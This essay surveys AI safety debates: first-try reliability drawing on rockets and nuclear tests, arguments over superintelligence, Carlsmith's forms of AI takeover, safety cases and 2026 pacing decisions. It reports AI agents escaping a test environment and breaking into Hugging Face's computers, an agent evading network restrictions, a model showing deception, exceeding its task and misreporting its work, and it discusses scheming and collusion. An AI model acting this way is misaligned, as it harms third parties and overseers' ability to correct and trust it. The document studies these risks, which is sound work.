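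Later events mostly support Mowshowitz. In another incident that July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hochberg, OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In September an agent in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its strongest models, as it had after the July break-in. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

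But OpenAI did look for causes after the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the tasks in that test had seemed impossible to the agents, and the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely, which is close to one of Hochberg's remedies. This is the kind of iteration Mowshowitz asks for, although the September incident suggests it had not yet solved the problem.

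### Steps that nobody can take back

OpenAI quickly withdrew the result its model had made public, but other researchers had already seen it. Six successive records in a public competition then built on it, and a model from Anthropic set one of them. The result was useful and harmless, but OpenAI could not have retrieved a dangerous one either.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does, is irreversible in the same way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a flaw for every user at once, or switch the model off. After it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run the model where the company cannot see it. The company can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone use it. Outside researchers can study a public model more thoroughly and may find flaws that the company missed,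 but this helps only people who install the correction.

There is a case for taking reversible steps first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's model has a dangerous flaw, and that six months of use on the company's own computers would reveal four out of five such flaws. If the company publishes the weights immediately, there is a 5% chance that it releases a dangerously flawed model that nobody can recall. If it waits and finds nothing, the chance is about 1%. Waiting delays access for researchers and businesses that need the weights, and it reduces the risk only if the company looks for flaws during those six months.

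### Losing the ability to notice

AI could also make people worse at correcting errors in general. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that this may be the most consequential failure in AI safety. Hospitals, airlines and similar institutions stay safe because people report mistakes, challenge decisions and learn from near misses. If an AI system is usually right, its users may stop checking it and lose the skill to do so. Some organisations keep a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to overrule the system, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight".

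A more accurate system can let more mistakes through if it produces more work than people can review. Suppose an office produces 100 reports a week, ten of them with a serious mistake, and a reviewer who reads them all catches nine. The office then adopts an AI system that writes 1,000 reports a week and makes serious mistakes in 2% of them. The reviewer still has time for only 100 reports, which contain about two of the 20 mistakes. About 18 mistakes now get through each week instead of one, although each report is five times less likely to contain one.

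Kasneci and Kasneci's perspective paper does not measure how common such failures are. They expect some of the damage to build up slowly, such as when AI systems learn from text written by other AI systems and rare cases disappear from the record. Some of their evidence comes from simulations and controlled experiments, so the size of the problem in ordinary workplaces is uncertain.

However, an organisation can measure part of it. If reviewers approve nearly everything, either the AI system is very good or the reviewers have stopped reading. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a failure-finding task, like testing the furnace valve. The organisation should also record whether a reviewer who finds an error can stop the report from going out.

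## Can a dangerous system be made to work at the first attempt?

A system whose failure could leave no survivors has to work at the first attempt, because nobody would be left to fix it. Engineers sometimes manage this with new and complicated machines, but about half of new rocket designs fail on their first flight. Success seems to depend heavily on how much of the real task the engineers could rehearse.

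### First launches

Spaceflight has a long record of first attempts, because engineers can do little to fix a rocket after liftoff. *Analysis and Data* (2013), by the launch-database company Seradata, lists 22 brand-new rockets that first flew between 1990 and 2013.

| Flight | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Second | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Third | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
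| Fifth | 1 of 12 | 8% |

Only three of the ten rockets introduced from 2000 onwards failed on their first flight. Seradata took this as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable, but the sample is too small to tell. If the 11 failures had been spread at random among all 22 rockets, the newest ten would have had three or fewer about one time in ten. Seradata's later article *Gilmour Space's Eris rocket succumbs to the curse of maiden flights* puts the failure rate for first flights at 45%. The Space Review counted the first attempt to reach orbit by each family of rockets, going back to Sputnik, and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Established rockets do far better. Seradata's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures in 259 attempts to reach orbit that year, or 3%.

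Experienced teams also do better than these first-flight figures suggest. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) used a NASA database to examine the first two flights of American rockets from 1980 to 2017. They included only developers with at least five previous successful launches, and found 15 failures in 151 flights, or 10%. But they counted a rocket as new if it had a new engine or a different upper stage, so much of the typical "new" rocket had flown before.

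Cross and Vesely argue that probabilistic risk assessments were so optimistic about early flights because these assessments usually describe a mature rocket, whose builders have already found the design and installation errors by flying it. The risk on a first flight can be ten times higher. For an imaginary rocket with five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuelled motors, they estimated a 13% chance of failure on the first flight, falling to 7% after one success and 1.3% after ten. Using parts with a good record on other rockets would lower the first-flight estimate to 9%, but they warn that new technology may fail in ways that nobody has seen.

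A single success proves very little about a system's reliability. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one successful flight rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025. Payload (2025) called the flight "near-flawless" apart from the loss of a booster that the company had hoped to land. The Space Review reported that on the rocket's third flight, an engine produced too little thrust and left a satellite in an orbit too low for it to be saved.

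The most instructive failure is probably Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number that depended on this speed grew too large for the space the program allotted it, so the navigation computer shut down. The backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the nozzles hard to one side.

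Engineers had checked that number for Ariane 4 and correctly concluded that it would stay small enough. Ariane 5 failed because of a distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and operating conditions. Engineers could have tested the navigation unit on the ground using Ariane 5's planned flight path, but nobody did.

### What the successes had in common

The James Webb Space Telescope had to work at the first attempt because it operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut can repair it. It was too large for its rocket, so it launched folded up in December 2021 and took two weeks to open. NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission, but none of them failed. If each had worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work would have been about 3%. For a 90% chance of success,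 each could fail only about once in 3,300 attempts.

Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, explains how engineers achieve this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person.) Before he began studying AI safety, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built part of the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't try out their device there, but it worked the first time. Byrnes did not do this work himself and doesn't call himself an expert. He describes the method roughly like this:

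1. The engineers know exactly what the device must do, such as reporting a measurement every few milliseconds with no more than a stated error. They also know what temperatures, vibrations and other conditions it will meet.
2. They understand how it works well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails.
3. They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. A good test produces many measurements and not just a pass or a fail, because a measurement that disagrees with the prediction may reveal something the engineers left out.
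4. They test the whole device in conditions as realistic as they can manage, and again check that the measurements match.

The engineers who built Webb worked in a similar way. They spent about 100 days testing its mirrors and instruments in a giant refrigerated vacuum chamber, and repeatedly practised unfolding its sunshield. In 2018, after a test that exposed the spacecraft to launch-like noise, they found that fasteners had come loose from the sunshield's cover. The repairs caused a delay, but the same fault might have ended the mission if it had happened in space.

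The American and Soviet moon rockets offer a rough comparison. The American Saturn V succeeded on its first flight in 1967, after engineers had fired each of its stages on the ground. The Soviet N-1 failed on its first flight in 1969 and on its next three. Its builders had no test stand for the first stage, so that stage's thirty engines first ran together during a launch. The Soviet programme also had less money, so the missing test was not the only difference.

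Engineers can also practice on an earlier, cheaper system. According to *Approaches to lowering the cost of large space telescopes* (2023), a team's success rate rises significantly once it has launched several missions. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit. The losses were expensive, but the company survived and used what it had learned to build the much larger Falcon 9, which succeeded on its first flight.

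### Two calculations before a nuclear test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Physicists could not test this in advance, so they had to rely on calculation.

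Very hot gas radiates energy, and if it loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out. The physicists calculated that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even if nitrogen fused about as readily as they thought possible. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, and the air did not ignite. In a report written the following year, Teller and two colleagues still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin.

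A later calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons, but the yield was fifteen. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert, but lithium-7 also produced tritium in the explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September.

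The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb of about ten megatons sixteen months earlier. That bomb used liquid deuterium as fuel, so the designers learned nothing from its success about the danger from lithium-7.

The designers needed to know every important reaction in the bomb to predict Bravo's yield, but the physicists who ruled out ignition only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could deliberately exaggerate the danger in their assumptions. A moderate mistake in the ignition calculation would probably not have changed the answer. Engineers who want a system to work the first time should therefore look for questions that a rough answer with a wide margin can settle.

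Even so, a wide margin can't protect against every omission, and the chance of a mistake matters here as it did for GE's shutdown figure. If expert calculations about new nuclear reactions were seriously wrong only once in 1,000 times, the risk of error alone would be more than 300 times Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million. Independent checks would lower that risk, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1945 could have justified a figure as small as Compton's.

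### The argument about superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the alignment of superintelligent AI is a problem of this kind. In an essay on the dangers of AGI published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he reasons as follows:

1. Developers can learn from weak AI systems, because people survive those systems' failures.
2. At some point, developers will run a system capable of killing everyone.
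3. If that system is misaligned, it will do so, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
4. So whatever developers have learned from weaker systems has to work the first time they use it on a system this powerful.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that a dangerous AI system won't work at the first attempt. Developers train AI systems by observing what they do and correcting it, which is impossible if the behaviour to be corrected is fatal. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe training to dangerous conditions. Some problems may not arise until a system is very capable. A weak system cannot convincingly pretend to be aligned, for example, and it never has a real opportunity to overpower its developers. Developers could try to produce such problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every important one, and the laboratory version would have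 to resemble the real one closely enough for the same solution to work.

He would accept a system that did something hugely useful with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not demanding a worst-case guarantee, although critics sometimes read him that way. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that researchers would probably find out what works within a hundred years if they could try again after every catastrophe. But he argues that current methods are nowhere near good enough to succeed with only one try.

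Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and no climber can see which rung that is.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims as if they were the same. Webb's engineers similarly had only one try in space, but they found the loose fasteners before launch.

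### What makes a try critical?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that critical tries are very common. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water relies on it not containing a deadly poison, and would learn nothing useful from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely, so a critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. People have also succeeded at difficult first tries, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer situations that were similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that such practice may be impossible.

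He defines the critical moment as the point when AI systems gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. Before then, people can rely on the systems being too weak to do this, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Developers might not notice when that moment arrives, and succeeding the first time would not protect them from a later, more powerful system.

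Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Form | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Can people avoid ever facing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries to take over, without help from other AI systems | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordinated | Several AI systems agree to try together | Harder, because people may need AI systems to restrain other AI systems |
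| Short-term correlated | Many AI systems seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Harder still, because blocking communication between them does not prevent it |
| Long-term correlated | Many AI systems seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to notice and stop each one |

The best prospect is to prevent any single system from being able to take over, and Carlsmith thinks people should work towards that. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. If the defenders could join the attacker, the systems could take over together even if none could do so alone. People could reduce this danger by relying more on tools that do not pursue goals of their own, technology that people can check for themselves, and monitored channels that make secret agreements difficult.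 Carlsmith expects these measures to help against systems somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that they would work against much more capable ones.

The risk depends on how many AI systems seek power at the same time. Suppose there are ten systems, and people can contain three at once but not four. Each system has an independent 5% chance of starting to seek power in any given month. If people can contain a system within the month it starts, they fail only when four or more start in the same month. The chance of that is about 0.1%. Now suppose that in one month out of 100, a war weakens governments so much that all ten systems take the opportunity to seek power. The monthly risk rises to about 1%, even though the systems have not communicated.

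Slow containment is even more dangerous in this example. If it takes a year to deal with each system, the chance that at least four start within a given year is about 75%. Detecting and stopping a single misbehaving system quickly can therefore determine whether there is a long-term critical try at all, but it helps much less against one system that can take over by itself.

### The case that many lesser attempts come first

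OpenAI used to treat the arrival of AGI as a single leap. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, although the model was weak by later standards. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing systems step by step helps safety. But it also says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky.

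Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He worried that the new position favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Believing in gradual progress does not settle who should bear the burden of proof, since a company could believe in it and still require strong evidence of safety before each step.

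Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI as either harmless or unstoppable. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more important work. He thinks different abilities will pass the human level at different times, and that people will also become more capable by using AI for defence and safety research. If models develop a tendency to pursue hidden goals, he expects it to grow over several generations and cause visible harm long before any model could kill everyone.

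He accepts that developers might explain away each failure, or fail to find a remedy, and still end in catastrophe, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all". His argument also assumes that the most powerful systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones, as he expected in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). If they need a completely different design, he thinks they will take longer to arrive. One commenter replied that a new design could appear at any time, even while the current one continues to improve.

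Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, makes a narrower claim in a reply beneath *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She thinks humanity *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, while the book sets out to prove that everyone will certainly die. That proof requires certainty that current techniques will fail on future systems, and she sees no argument for such certainty unless there is a sharp break between current and future systems. She also doubts that there is a level of intelligence at which any system could take over the world. An AI system designing a biological weapon might still need years of laboratory experiments, and much would depend on how people responded in the meantime. Her objection to certainty is strong, but she agrees that the chance of everyone dying could be unacceptably high.

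Events in 2026 supported part of Barak's prediction. OpenAI's long-running model evaded restrictions in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company was able to pause it and learn from the failure. Such failures came well before any that would have been fatal. They don't show whether the lessons will apply to a system that could win a conflict with its developers.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz explains why lessons from earlier AI models might not apply to later ones. He accepts releasing models in steps for now, as long as companies use what they learn partly to decide when to stop. But he expects abrupt changes in which existing safeguards stop working. A new ability that defeats a safeguard may at the same time make failure far more dangerous. SpaceX could learn from Falcon 1's failures because its next rocket, though larger, faced much the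 same physics and could not try to evade the company's tests, as an AI model might.

### Why small steps may not be enough

Byrnes argues that it makes little difference whether progress is gradual or sudden. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI systems that have no opportunity to seize power. Eventually there may be millions of systems that do have the opportunity, working faster than people and inventing new technology, and the methods will have to work on those systems however many small steps led to them. A commenter on Barak's essay described a similar gap between situations where people can learn from their failures and situations where "failure kills the observer".

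Even if progress is gradual, the answer depends partly on how patient a misaligned system would be. Another commenter imagined an AI system whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. If it acts as soon as the chance reaches 10%, people will defeat it nine times out of ten and learn a great deal. If it waits until the chance reaches 90%, people will see good behaviour for 89 days and then probably lose.

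A system may have reasons to act early, such as the risk that a newer model with different goals will replace it. Barak also points out that there will be many copies of each model and many companies making them, so some would probably act too soon and expose the others. If 100 copies each had an independent 5% chance of acting early, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%. But copies of one model may reason alike, and if they all reach the same decision about when to act, 100 copies provide no more warning than one.

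Researchers could also lose the ability to study deceptive systems before those systems become dangerous. One of Barak's critics supposed that AI systems learn to hide their aims reliably at one level of ability, but become able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the clumsy deceivers below the first level, while their methods would have to work on skilled ones up to the second. Barak agreed that deception and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but thought researchers could still learn something useful from current models, even if it was that the problem was getting worse.

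High-reliability engineers cross such gaps by understanding the device, as Byrnes's former colleagues did with the solar probe. He sees no way yet to do this for AGI, because engineers must first specify what the system has to do. A bridge designer can do that for a bridge, but someone who wants an AI system to found and run a company as successful as Amazon cannot. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud-computing business, because none existed. Much of the system's value would come from doing things that nobody had thought to specify.

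One reply is to specify only what the system must *not* do. A commenter cited Nancy Leveson's methods, which begin with the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them. Byrnes answers that a capable system will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it follows only their wording. If it reliably follows their spirit, he says, a long list is unnecessary, but nobody knows how to build such a system. He dismisses lists too quickly, since even a well-meaning system may need to be told what people object to, but he is right that lengthening a list does not give a system the goal of following it.

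Another commenter suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes replies that this would give reliability without robustness, like a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but might work 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. A third commenter hoped that if only one copy in 1,000 were misaligned, the others could keep it in check, much as reliable institutions control unreliable people. Like any redundancy, this would not help if all the copies shared the same fault.

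Byrnes concludes that AI developers need the engineers' methods anyway, probably with a specification of the system's motives instead of its actions, though he admits he doesn't know what that would look like. As an analogy, he says that someone who fears a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains nothing by first testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on.

The analogy is sound if each test shows only that the air did not burn. But physicists could also use a small explosion to measure how quickly hot air loses energy, check their theory against the result, and then calculate what a larger bomb would do. Small steps help if researchers can measure something that changes before disaster and have good reason to trust their account of how it changes. Barak hopes to track models' tendency to pursue hidden goals across generations. That would give developers a trend,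 but it might not hold for the next model. The designers of Castle Bravo also had a successful earlier test, and they misjudged how the lithium-7 in the new bomb would behave.

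## How does a deadline change the choice?

Developers need time to prove a system safe, test it thoroughly or understand how it works. During that time, a careless developer may launch something dangerous. Waiting makes people safer only if it reduces the risk from the developer's own system by more than the risk grows elsewhere.

### Two plans and a rival

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of real risks. Suppose an AI developer can choose between two plans:

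- Plan A is to wait five years for a worst-case guarantee, which has a 30% chance of arriving. If it arrives, the launch carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't, the developer launches anyway at a risk of 4%.
- Plan B is to launch after one year at a risk of 5%.

Each year until the developer launches its system, others have a probability h of causing a catastrophe. After the launch, the system prevents them from doing so.

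The average launch risk under Plan A is 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 4%, or 2.83%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore (1 − h)⁵ × 0.9717 under Plan A and (1 − h) × 0.95 under Plan B.

| Yearly risk from others (h) | Total risk under Plan A | Total risk under Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 12.2% | 6.9% |

The plans break even near h = 0.56%. In general, another year of waiting is worth it if it lowers the launch risk by more than about h. Plan A's four extra years lower the launch risk from 5% to 2.83%, or about 0.54 percentage points a year, so Plan A is the worse choice once others add more than roughly that much risk a year.

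The strength of the guarantee hardly affects the result, because the guarantee probably won't arrive at all. If the risk with a guarantee were 1% instead of 0.1%, the break-even point would fall only to 0.49%. The chance that the guarantee arrives matters much more. At h = 1%, that chance would have to be 74% for Plan A to match Plan B. A shorter wait would also help Plan A. If easier proofs cut the wait from five years to two, its total risk at h = 1% would be 4.8%. If an early launch carried a 10% risk, Plan A would be better until h reached 1.9%.

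The case for hurrying depends most of all on the assumption that the launch stops the danger from others. If others remain just as dangerous for the full five years under either plan, the total risk at h = 1% is 7.6% under Plan A and 9.7% under Plan B, and Plan A is better for any value of h. A developer who wants to launch early because its rivals are reckless should therefore explain how its own system would restrain them.

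### What a safety case has to show

In the example, everyone knows the launch risk. A real developer would have to estimate it and persuade others that the estimate is sound, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. The regulator sets a goal and leaves the developer to argue that a particular system meets it in a particular setting. The developer starts the argument when design begins and revises it until the system is retired.

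Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. A developer first describes the system and where it will operate, then lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, such as the model copying itself off the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model. Finally it argues that no part of the system is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes, alone or together with other parts. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They describe four kinds of argument:

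| Argument | What the developer claims | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers may have missed a strategy or failed to bring out the system's full ability |
| Control | The system could not cause one under the existing restrictions and monitoring | The system or its users may find a way around them |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but will not | It may behave differently in rare or new situations, or be waiting for a good opportunity |
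| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers need a trustworthiness argument of their own |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their systems became more capable, so the simplest argument, that a system is unable to do serious damage, would stop working first. It has already stopped working for some cyberattacks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to rely on arguments about the model's restrictions or its character.

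### High assurance by a deadline

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI companies probably won't make strong safety cases in time. A strong case, in his sense, would show that a company's total existential risk over its lifetime stays below 0.25%. He put the chance that companies will make such a case at less than 20% if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

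One obstacle to keeping the risk that low is theft. A company would have to protect its model from the most capable states' best hackers, even if stealing it were among those states' top priorities. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this in four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while pretending to be aligned. Even if all the evidence about scheming turned out to be favourable, Greenblatt might still put its probability at around 3%, which is twelve times the limit. Restrictions on the model could lower the risk further, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not achieve a tenfold reduction and stay competitive.

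Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, they might add about six years' worth of research, but about five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold. The company would first need another safety case showing that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

Catastrophe may still be unlikely. A model might have an 80% chance of being safe while its developer has no way to find out whether it is. A strict demand for assurance would require the developer to hold the model back whether or not it was safe. A limit of 0.25% also stays fixed when further safety becomes too expensive, unlike the British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable.

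Greenblatt did not expect companies to pause until they had a strong case, and thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't. Such a pause might last many years, and the company might lose its place at the frontier, where it could use its AI to reduce the danger from others. Plan B rests on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. Greenblatt expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason this way too, so a company's belief that it is the responsible one should carry little weight.

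Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the practice. Most safety cases for AI focus on the moment of deployment and rest on tests that revealed no danger in the finished model. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company has already built. In one example they give from the AI literature, a diagram connects the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly to evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

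Greenblatt wanted companies to concentrate on collecting evidence about risk, and Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case do this from the start of development. That would be an improvement, especially if developers recorded how each training decision affected the risk of deception. But it would not remove the obstacles Greenblatt describes. Unlike aircraft engineers, who know which design decisions prevent an engine from breaking up, AI developers do not yet know which training decisions prevent scheming.

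Regulators might also accept weak safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve the next model. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. He would rather limit AI research now than wait for a safety case to fail.

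### Starting with a rough version

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that companies manage AI risk the way they develop software. They would start with a "minimum viable product" that is good enough to use and learn from. He thought that rigorous risk management of the kind used in nuclear power could take decades to develop for AI. Delaying AI that long seemed unrealistic to him, and having no safeguards in the meantime seemed dangerous.

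Karnofsky's main examples were if-then commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind described its commitments as exploratory, and OpenAI labelled its own a beta version. Karnofsky thought critics should focus less on the documents' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised them. By that standard the companies were doing poorly, since few had published any revisions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

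Some of what he hoped for has since happened. OpenAI acted on an if-then commitment when it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which required stronger safeguards. Early commitments had only aspired to independent oversight, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends a similar approach to governments, proposing that they agree on some safeguards today and strengthen the rules as they learn.

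With this approach, as with any trial and error, companies learn some lessons only after something goes wrong. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards. If-then commitments require such tests, so in this case a safety procedure created the danger.

### Two delays in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up some time for the sake of safety. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people asked of it without checking back. It also did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of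 whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This case was relatively easy because OpenAI could compare the new model with one that people were already using. But such a comparison would not show whether a model that did slightly better than its predecessor was still too dangerous.

Anthropic acted earlier in the process, before pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.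 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to alignment and other safety work. Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. The transfer of staff is better evidence of a real sacrifice than the dates of the pause, because those people would otherwise have been making Anthropic's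 models more capable.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei had argued for a slowdown two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

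Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone in a serious way, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work on them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

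In terms of the waiting model, he claims that a year of waiting now lowers the launch risk much more than it did in 2023. This is plausible, since researchers now have real failures to study. It is also a reason not to have waited at the start, and supporters of early worst-case guarantees would have to answer it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects stopping altogether. He considers a halt infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He proposes that governments require risk assessments and independent tests, and have the power to block dangerous models. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

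Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that care and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

### How much time a delay buys

Delaying one stage of development may hardly slow overall progress, because the company's other research continues. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much time various measures would gain. Its figures for the six-week delay and the waiting periods come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The last figure comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to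 make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
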